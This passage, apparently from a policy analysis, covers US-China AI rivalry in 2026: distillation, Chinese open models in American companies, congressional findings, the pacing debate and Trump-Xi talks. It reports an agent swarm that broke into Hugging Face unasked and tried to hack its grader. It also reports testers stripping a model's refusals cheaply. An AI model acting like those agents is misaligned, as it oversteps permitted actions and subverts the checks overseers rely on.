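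The agencies recommend milder steps, including stricter identity checks and watching for accounts that run day and night. They also suggest quietly sending suspected distillers to weaker models, which could harm honest customers flagged by mistake. Suppose a company has a million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts but also flags 2% of the honest ones. The detector would flag about 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 19,500 honest ones.

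### Two loops

Better protection of American models would not remove an advantage that China gained from the wide use of its own. Ngor Luong, an analyst at the USCC, described such an advantage in the March 2026 staff paper "Two Loops":

- **The digital loop.** Chinese laboratories publish their models, and developers around the world adapt them and publish the results. The laboratories learn from this work and release better models, which attract more developers. By the end of 2025 there were more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.
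- **The physical loop.** Factories and robots that use AI produce data, which developers use to improve the AI.

A factory that wants to inspect its products can take a small, free Chinese model, adapt it with pictures from its own production line and run it on modest hardware. Luong infers that American chip controls, which are meant to limit the training of frontier models, do little to stop this, and that if small models matter most for industry, Washington "could be targeting the wrong layer of the competition".

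The inference is sound for quality inspection in a factory, but the loops still depend on strong base models, which take a lot of compute to train. According to the USCC, xAI used about 33 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. If the controls hold back the next Qwen, everyone who builds on it will start from a weaker model.

American companies can also use whatever the digital loop produces, because the models are free to download. The physical loop would be harder to share, but the paper's evidence for it is slight. It cites a factory in Guangdong that used AI inspection to save a little over 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. Luong also acknowledges that Chinese developers are short of shared data.

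Luong's argument is mainly about industrial strength. Even if chip controls don't stop China from running better factories, they could still slow its progress towards AGI.

### Three American companies

The warning about dependence got its fullest treatment in "Beijing's AI Playbook", which the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published on 20 November 2026. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had opened a joint inquiry seven months earlier. They collected documents from three companies, received classified briefings and met federal agencies and researchers behind closed doors. The details of how the companies use Chinese models come from Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026):

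- **Airbnb** runs adapted Qwen models on American servers. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- **Anysphere**, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model, Composer 2, on one of Moonshot's Kimi models. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the base model.
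- **DoorDash** has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

The committees called these cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". Airbnb says its AI runs "overwhelmingly" on American models, and neither it nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer. DoorDash's threshold is low, since 25 families at $5,000 each would total only $125,000.

The cases are good evidence that companies use Chinese models, but weaker evidence that they depend on them. DoorDash said it might need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses. Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

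The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later paid $5 billion to replace it and similar equipment from ZTE. The comparison is partly apt, because adapted and renamed models can be harder to find than a radio on a tower. But a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it without help from its developer, and companies often replace their models anyway as better ones come out.

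The more serious danger is losing access to future models. The chairmen note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Either could leave American companies with ageing models, though they would have time to switch.

### How much Americans use Chinese models

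OpenRouter is an American service that passes requests on to many different models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens requested through it from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Tom Uren (2026) in the legal and security publication Lawfare. The Chinese share was therefore between 30% and 60%.

The committees warned that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because it misses companies that run them on their own machines. The data could also overstate their share, because many large customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google rather than through OpenRouter. Developers who use a service for comparing models are also probably more sensitive to price than most.

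American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If that were the average difference, open models with 60% of OpenRouter's tokens would bring in only about 5% of the money. The difference is much smaller for models of similar quality. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index, and GPT-5.2 cost four times as much, at $4.81 per million tokens compared with $1.20. Uren points out that running a downloaded model privately also has costs, which the committees did not evaluate.

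### The five findings

The committees published at least some evidence for each of their five findings:

| Finding | Main public evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Americans use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of the use is hard to track | The three companies' records; 41% of a year's downloads from the leading open-model site | Downloads do not show how much people use a model |
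| Low cost, customisation and good performance drive adoption, and there is no competitive American alternative | The companies' statements; a ranking with the best American open model tenth, behind six Chinese ones | Rankings change with each release |
| Much of China's apparent progress rests on copying, and American firms sell it training data | The September advisory; a Forbes estimate of $500 million a year in data sales | No measured share of progress; the sales figure is unconfirmed |
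| Beijing uses open models to make other countries dependent | A State Council call for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence"; state support for developers | Companies also publish models to win users and attract talent |
| The security risks are growing | Tests of code quality and of Zhipu's hacking ability | Some of the risks apply to any open model |

There is also a classified annex, but the table of contents does not link it to any particular finding, so readers cannot tell which conclusions it strengthens or by how much.

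Uren finds the committees' treatment of the security risks "a bit handwavy". They warned that ordinary evaluations might miss dangerous behaviour in Chinese models, but he says this is true of any AI system. DoorDash's precautions reassured him, because the company treats everything its models produce as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering.

His criticism is fair about hidden flaws. The committees' public case includes no example of a secret instruction in a model, although nobody can yet read a model's parameters well enough to rule one out. The committees had firmer evidence on two other points. Researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned a politically sensitive topic. An American developer also reported in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic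 had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Testers spent about $4,400 to cut the rate at which Zhipu's model refused harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

The chairmen concluded that nobody can still assume China is "safely six months behind" in hacking. A five-month lag is hardly different from a six-month one, so the important change is that anyone can now download abilities that an American company had kept from the public. The chairmen cite South Korea, where an attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to break into several large banks in the autumn of 2026. Banning American companies from using Chinese models would not prevent such an attack, because criminals could still download them.

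### Proposed bans and an American alternative

The committees made 12 recommendations, which range from bans to subsidies. The main ones would:

- keep Chinese models out of federal systems and work on federal contracts, with a narrow waiver process
- keep them out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water
- stop local authorities and others from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants
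- create a standard for tracing where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product
- test Chinese models systematically
- launch a national programme to build American open-weight models

The Department of Homeland Security has already banned DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies in an order made public in October, and the committees want to extend the ban to other Chinese developers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

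The administration has been more cautious towards private companies. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in July that it could sanction Chinese companies for distillation, but as of November it had not punished any. Officials were considering whether to make companies such as Airbnb disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. The Hindustan Times describes this as a "name and shame" campaign that would avoid new restrictions.

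A ban on Chinese models in federal systems is the easiest to justify, since the government handles sensitive data and can afford to pay more. It would work only if agencies knew which models their suppliers used. Cursor's customers, for example, did not know that it used Kimi until an outsider found out. The government therefore needs a way to trace models before it imposes a ban, or at least at the same time.

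Uren thinks the programme to build American models is the best of the 12 ideas. The government would give developers public computing power, buy their models, and arrange lawful access to American frontier models for training. That access could amount to distillation with permission, and Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby hard against it. If distillation is as effective as the three agencies believe, American developers allowed to do it legally should be able to close much of the gap with Chinese open models. Matching Chinese prices would be harder because, according to the chairmen, Chinese laboratories are running heavy losses with state help.

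## The 2026 debate on slowing down, and the talks with Beijing

Chip controls, import bans and investment limits restrict what China can buy from the United States or sell to it. In 2026 Americans also began to debate seriously whether to slow their own AI development. Fear of China shaped this debate too, because even the best-known advocate of slowing down thinks the United States can safely do so only while it is ahead.

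### What raised the question

In July, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Nobody had asked them to attack it, and they also tried to hack the program grading them. An open letter that month, "Pacing the Frontier", gave the debate the term "pacing", which now means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, alone or by agreement.

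Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which did little damage, but he worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His warning deserves attention because he sees unreleased models, but outsiders can't check it without access to those models.

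He thinks calls to slow down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models are strong enough to do so. He does not want to stop training new models, but he believes that if developers had "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on safety, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support.

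### Amodei's case for a large lead

The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so they could check what the company does. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need government help, since competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

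China matters long before the last step, because it limits how far the democracies can go in the second. Amodei reasons like this:

1. A Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. Chinese developers might lose control of their systems, and if they didn't, China could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.
2. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the American lead shrinks.
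3. The democracies can therefore slow down only by as much as they lead.
4. So they should keep the lead "as large as possible". Amodei backs limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.
5. Developers can then use the time for safety work, and an agreement with China would give them more of it.

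Ben Buchanan, the former Biden adviser, argues for the same use of a lead over China. Both men value a lead because it would let the US slow down later to work on safety. This gives people who worry about China and people who worry about AI itself a reason to support the same chip controls. But they will agree only until it is time to slow down, and neither man can make a future president or a rival company do that.

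Amodei also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and would benefit from most of the measures in the fourth step. But the company committed itself to the evaluators before anyone else had agreed to match it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He was no softer on China than before, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and that Washington should seek coordination with Beijing on safety while keeping its export controls.

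### How much time a lead buys

Suppose the United States leads by 6.5 months of progress at today's speed, which is close to the best estimates in late 2026. If American developers slow to half speed while Chinese developers carry on as before, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 13 months. In that time the Americans make 6.5 months of progress, so they reach any given level of capability up to 6.5 months later than they would have at full speed, which gives them that much extra time for safety work.

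In general, if *L* is the lead and *u* and *c* are the American and Chinese speeds as fractions of today's, then

time until the lead is gone = *L* / (*c* − *u*)

extra time gained = (1 − *u*) × *L* / (*c* − *u*)

When China stays at full speed, *c* is 1 and the extra time is *L*, or 6.5 months. Stopping completely would gain the same amount of time, only sooner. Amodei's third step is therefore correct as arithmetic, but the gain is well short of the 12 to 24 months he hopes for, and it uses up the whole lead. If the United States wanted to stay three months ahead, it would gain only 3.5 months.

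The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions. In every row below, American developers work at half speed.

| Assumption | Lead at the start | China's speed | Lead gone after | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China carries on as before | 6.5 months | 100% | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| China slows because it follows American models | 6.5 months | 75% | 26 months | 13 months |
| Controls have first widened the lead | 12 months | 100% | 24 months | 12 months |
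| Both sides agree to half speed | 6.5 months | 50% | Never | 12 months after two years, 24 after four |
| China speeds up by automating its research | 6.5 months | 150% | 6.5 months | 3.25 months |

The second row may be realistic. Chinese laboratories learn from American models by distilling them and studying what they can do, so they would have less to copy if American companies released new models more slowly. The newsletter essay *America First* argues that coordination among American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere for this reason. It adds that companies can delay releases without slowing their internal work as much, which would protect the American lead. The essay starts from a rough estimate by the independent researcher Gavin Leech of what drives progress in Chinese models, and calls its own conclusion speculation. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress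 depends on copying, so 75% is only a guess.

The third row leaves out the time it takes to widen the lead. If tighter controls cut China to three-quarters speed while American companies continued at full speed, the lead would grow by a quarter of a month each month and take 22 months to go from 6.5 months to 12. By then, American models would be nearly two years more advanced, well past the period in which Amodei fears a dangerous swarm. Tightening the controls and slowing down at the same time would do more for safety than tightening the controls first and slowing down later. With China at three-quarters speed, the calculation is the same as in the second row, and the gain is 13 months.

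The last row should worry supporters of pacing. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would stop American companies from automating all of their research, while a Chinese company such as Zhipu, which wants its next model to train itself, could continue. Zhipu's chip shortage makes a 50% speed-up hard, but American chip sales could ease that shortage.

President Trump put the American lead at a year to a year and a half, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), while refusing to put "brakes" on AI. If he were right, the US could slow down more than Amodei's plan requires at a minimum. Going at half speed would gain it 12 to 18 months, even if China continued at full speed. China's measured lag has mostly been between four and nine months, so Trump was probably too optimistic. But believing the lead was larger should have made him more willing to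 slow down, and it didn't.

### How far ahead is far enough?

On a trip to Washington, Qian heard from several people that stricter controls would widen the US lead and so make the United States more comfortable with pacing. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and no one had a clear answer. She concluded from the policies that the real answer is "the larger, the better", in which case the time to slow down would never come.

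If China stays at full speed, the United States needs a lead equal to the extra time it wants plus whatever margin it wants to keep. Amodei's year or two plus a three-month margin would require a lead of 15 to 27 months. An advocate who named such a figure would let others tell when the condition had been met, but would also have to admit that the United States is far short of it.

Qian thinks the reluctance comes from several beliefs about China that almost no test score would change. Some concern three inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and the others concern three areas where China competes using finished AI (commercialisation, the use of open-weight models, and the spread of AI through the economy). She asks whether each belief is true and whether it would matter during a slowdown.

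Of the researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87% were still at American institutions in 2025. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. These figures are good evidence against a sudden exodus of talent. Those who fear one usually cite prominent researchers who have returned to China, such as Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Yao Shunyu of Tencent. The figures are less informative about the growing number of people who train in China and never leave.

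China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that China has less per person. Neither point is very strong, because AI depends on how much power China can add for data centres, and China builds power stations quickly. Her better reply is that electricity is no use without chips. China can use cheap power to run less efficient chips, but power can't replace the advanced chips and memory it lacks, at least not within a year or two.

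Qian points out that raw data mainly helps with pre-training, the first stage of training. This limits the advantage that China is said to get from the data its surveillance and huge internet companies collect. Chinese-language content makes up only about 1.1% of the web, and much of the data in Chinese apps is closed to outsiders, so laboratories in both countries train mostly on the same Western internet data. Developers now get more of their gains from later stages, which need specially made exercises. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that these stages took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 55% by late 2026, with pre-training falling from 67% to 7% over the same period. China's industry for making such exercises is much less developed.

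The three beliefs about finished AI lead to a different argument. If China is better at putting AI to use, the United States' lead at the frontier may be its only advantage, and so the one it should be least willing to risk. I take this argument more seriously than Qian does. But it is a reason to get American firms to use the models they already have, which they could do during a slowdown.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, asks what it means to lead in AI. He agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but notes that a country can be ahead in test scores, hacking, robots, factory use or autonomous weapons without being ahead in all of them. He thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. China would gain a serious strategic advantage if it could break into American weapons systems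 and the United States could neither detect nor repair the damage, whereas a model that scored two points higher would not provide one. The drones Amodei writes about would also need minerals, factories, trained engineers and military units, which a better model does not supply.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape control and then assuming that it would obey Beijing. This is partly unfair, because Amodei says Chinese projects would be dangerous whether or not they kept control of their AI. His claim in the same sentence that losing control is a risk "US companies are carefully preventing" is weaker. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company, and by Amodei's own account, similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

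A very large lead might be dangerous too. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or attack the American effort before the advantage became permanent. This suggests that Amodei's fourth step could undermine the fifth, because China has less reason to trust a country that is trying to increase its lead as fast as it can. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance.

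Other critics objected that the plan was too kind to China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump, who responded to the essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins". That response does not address most of Bauschard's questions or the possibility that the winner could lose control of the AI it has built.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and others attended the meeting but did not sign.

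The document is one page long and describes four layers of checks:

- controls inside the company, to monitor what its models can do and to keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The third layer resembles Amodei's first step, but none of the four layers limits the speed of development. The accord is also voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" and the text allows the measures to be made law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for neither a common auditor nor a single method. Companies can therefore choose their own auditors and tests, and one could pass an easy test while another failed a hard one.

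An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and gave officials 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition of the new term.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who was previously a federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, who oversees research at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are members, and David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

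The task force has 120 days to report to Trump on the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The reported charter also covers whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a rule would have applied to the summer's incidents.

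But keeping the lead comes first. In Trump's announcement, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, the first task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. He did not mention the risk of being first with a system that nobody can control. He has cited how the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission manage risk as models for AI. Amodei also drew on banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, so the two men may agree more about how to manage AI's risks than about how fast to develop it.

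Democrats objected that a task force can't replace enforceable rules. They won both houses of Congress in November's elections and will be able to write such rules when they take control in January. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the critics, is reworking a bill on frontier AI to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, Lau and colleagues report. But some Democrats share Republicans' concern about the American lead. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety wants to curb the dangers "without sacrificing American leadership".

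### Beijing, Washington, Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and AI came up each time. The two governments' accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13 to 15 May | A "constructive relationship of strategic stability" | The same relationship, and a formal dialogue on governing AI |
| Washington, 24 and 25 September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for incidents | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for incidents |
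| Shenzhen, 19 November | Humans always involved in military decisions that use AI | Joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

The title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May visit refers to deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Beijing confirmed the AI dialogue a few days later, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), which also reported that both governments worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. This was a sensible place to begin, because neither side gains if a gang obtains a dangerous model. An AI governance centre at Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two powers.

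The September agreement was more concrete. The White House fact sheet announced the dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, compared the channel to the Cold War line between the White House and the Kremlin, but pointed out that most governments have no AI department, so it is not obvious whom to call.

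Greer said that the talks did not cover advanced chips, which he called "the crown jewels of American technology", according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. Amodei likewise wants Washington to talk to China about safety while keeping chip controls out of the talks. Leaving chips out may also limit what the talks can achieve, since chips are what China most wants from the United States.

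Neither leader offered to slow down. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and he had earlier dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Xi sounds much more cautious, but a promise of human control commits him to little while the term is undefined and nobody checks compliance.

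The American and Chinese accounts of Shenzhen differ more. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites a line from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi tells Trump that the two countries should work together on security risks and keep AI under human control. That line is broader and does not mention weapons. Both accounts could be true, but an American official's description on television is weak evidence that China made a commitment, especially on a military matter.

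Bessent's wording would also leave both armed forces a good deal of freedom. An officer who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute is "involved", and a drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish may not count as a "major" action. The agreement Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, covered much less, but both governments put it in writing.

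On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's position leaves room for a deal between the two countries, since that wouldn't be a global rule. Xi's call came three days after the *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion.

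### What an agreement would have to verify

If the two governments agreed to half speed, each would want to check that the other was complying. Outsiders can count chips but may miss better algorithms, a problem Arnold raised about deterrence. As algorithms improved, a fixed limit on compute would allow more progress every year. Inspectors would also need to test each company's best models, including unreleased ones, and find out how much of the research AI systems were doing by themselves.

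Only someone inside the company can see most of this, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. But Washington would hardly give Chinese evaluators an employee's access to Anthropic, since they might copy its models, and Beijing would have the same fear about Americans at DeepSeek. Each country might instead use its own evaluators and exchange the results, with chip counts and power use as an independent check, or both might accept inspectors from a third country.

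Verification would not have to be perfect. If both sides promised half speed and China secretly continued at full speed, the American lead would shrink by half a month every month. If inspectors discovered this after six months, the United States would have lost three months of its lead and would still be 3.5 months ahead. The lead that Amodei wants to protect would therefore also make an agreement safer for the United States to sign, because it could discover cheating late and still be ahead.

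China has no such lead to protect it. If American companies cheated for six months, China would fall from 6.5 months behind to 9.5, and the United States has far more chips to cheat with. Beijing therefore has good reason to demand stricter checks than Washington needs, but Washington could not yet provide them. Under the accord, outside auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and no one has to collect their findings in a form that the government could show to anyone else.

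## Whether fear of China causes the policies or is used to justify them

American officials have cited competition with China as a reason both to tighten chip controls and to loosen them, and President Trump cites it as a reason not to slow AI development. Since officials have used the same reason to support opposite policies, something else may determine which policy they choose. Some researchers argue that AI companies spread the idea of a race because it helped them win contracts and avoid regulation. Others reply that officials feared China before most of this lobbying began.

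### The case against the industry

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes the fullest case that companies promoted the race story. It draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper that the article's author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, so the two works are a single body of evidence.

Some of that evidence is how executives have talked about China. Mark Zuckerberg went jogging in Tiananmen Square in 2016, while he was courting the Chinese government. In 2018, when senators questioned him about a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded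 that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

Companies also cite China in support of very different requests. OpenAI's submission on the 2025 AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it for every proposal, from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for a website aimed at Californians, which said a 2024 bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the reasons he published were about its focus on the largest models.

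Tech companies' political spending is easier to document than its effect on policy. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft spent millions on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to Tech Policy Press. Lobbying filings list amounts and subjects, but not the arguments lobbyists used in meetings. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that has raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that, in its view, would help China gain superiority in AI.

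Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, has said that when he brings up China, policymakers who favour regulation start talking about beating the Chinese, according to Responsible Statecraft. This is useful testimony about how lobbyists work, though someone who uses an argument often has a motive to believe it succeeds.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked unfettered AI development to American values and that several senators then made the same link. But witnesses normally give their statements before senators question them, so the order of speakers is weak evidence of who persuaded whom. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that industry-motivated actors have been the main promoters of the idea of an AI race since the mid-2010s, and that they use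 it to resist regulation.

The evidence shows that companies used the race story, often cynically, and stood to profit from it, but it can't show what Washington would have done without them. Transformer discloses a connection to the events it describes through its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which supported two of the research organisations that shaped President Biden's chip policy and has close links with Anthropic.

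### What officials already believed

According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race began with China's 2017 national AI plan. Defence officials were easily persuaded that the US could lose. In a review of academic and policy writing on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks found that the idea came largely from state actors and policy commentators who saw AI as important to national security. They also report that critics think the idea serves technology companies and defence contractors.

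The people behind the 2022 chip controls had mostly come from research organisations and government. According to Transformer, they included Ben Buchanan and Jason Matheny, who had worked on risks to human survival at Oxford. Axios later reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. These private remarks fit what the administration did, though officials still want to make an impression when they talk to reporters.

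The reply is less convincing as a claim about who came first. Matheny had served on the NSCAI alongside Eric Schmidt and several technology executives. By 2021, industry and government had been exchanging people and ideas for years, so looking for a single origin is probably pointless.

Knowing where the fear came from also would not settle whether it is justified. China's developers are a few months behind the American frontier, regardless of who benefits from pointing it out.

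R. David Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that the race was "a rationalization of policy" in the United States and not the main motive for most of it. He thought the idea of a race was more deeply built into Chinese policy, a claim Ó hÉigeartaigh would dispute. Edelman left government long before these decisions, so his view is an informed interpretation of officials' motives rather than a firsthand account.

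### Where fear and profit disagree

A better way to tell whether fear of China causes a policy or is used to justify it is to compare what each explanation predicts. A government that feared China would speed up permits for data centres, but so would one that wanted to please AI companies, so faster permits are not evidence for either explanation. Neither is light regulation, as long as officials believe that rules slow American developers down.

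Chip sales are more informative because a government that feared China would want to block them, while Nvidia wants them approved. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two explanations start out equally likely, and that a government driven by fear has a 20% chance of approving a large sale while one driven by industry has a 70% chance. An approval would then reduce the probability of the fear explanation from 50% to about 22%. One such decision can be stronger evidence than many decisions that are about equally likely under both explanations.

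Biden's controls cost American chipmakers sales, which is good evidence that fear of China drove them. Trump's approval of H200 sales to China suggests that fear did not drive his policy, although David Sacks, then his AI adviser, argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips is safer. National security experts were unconvinced and had already objected when the administration resumed H20 sales, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

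Divisions within the industry complicate the test. At an event in September 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", while Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD saw an opportunity to spread American technology, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Anthropic gains if its Chinese competitors are short of chips, so strict export controls may also please part of the industry.

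The test works for individual politicians too. *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Representative Brian Mast calls America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest. Mast has also fought for chip controls that Nvidia opposes, which suggests that his language is sincere rather than theatre.

### The fight over state AI laws

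At a hearing he held on AI competitiveness in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and the committee's leading Democrat, Maria Cantwell, said much the same. Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him when it describes how the race idea has encouraged deregulation.

Days later, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters said 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. The ban would have affected laws that had little to do with frontier models, such as Colorado's rules against discrimination by automated systems. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 to 214.

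Cruz rewrote the ban in the Senate so that it applied to states that accepted certain federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general opposed the House version, and 17 Republican governors asked the Senate to drop the idea. Amodei also criticised the ten-year ban, although he warns about China more often than most executives.

At the end of June, Cruz agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws protecting children and performers. Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee has a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, withdrew her support the next day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with Cruz in the majority.

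Supporters tried again in November through the annual defence bill. Trump called for a single federal standard and warned that China would otherwise catch up easily. Congress again left the ban out. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband funds, but the order could not repeal any state law by itself. It described the United States as in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI.

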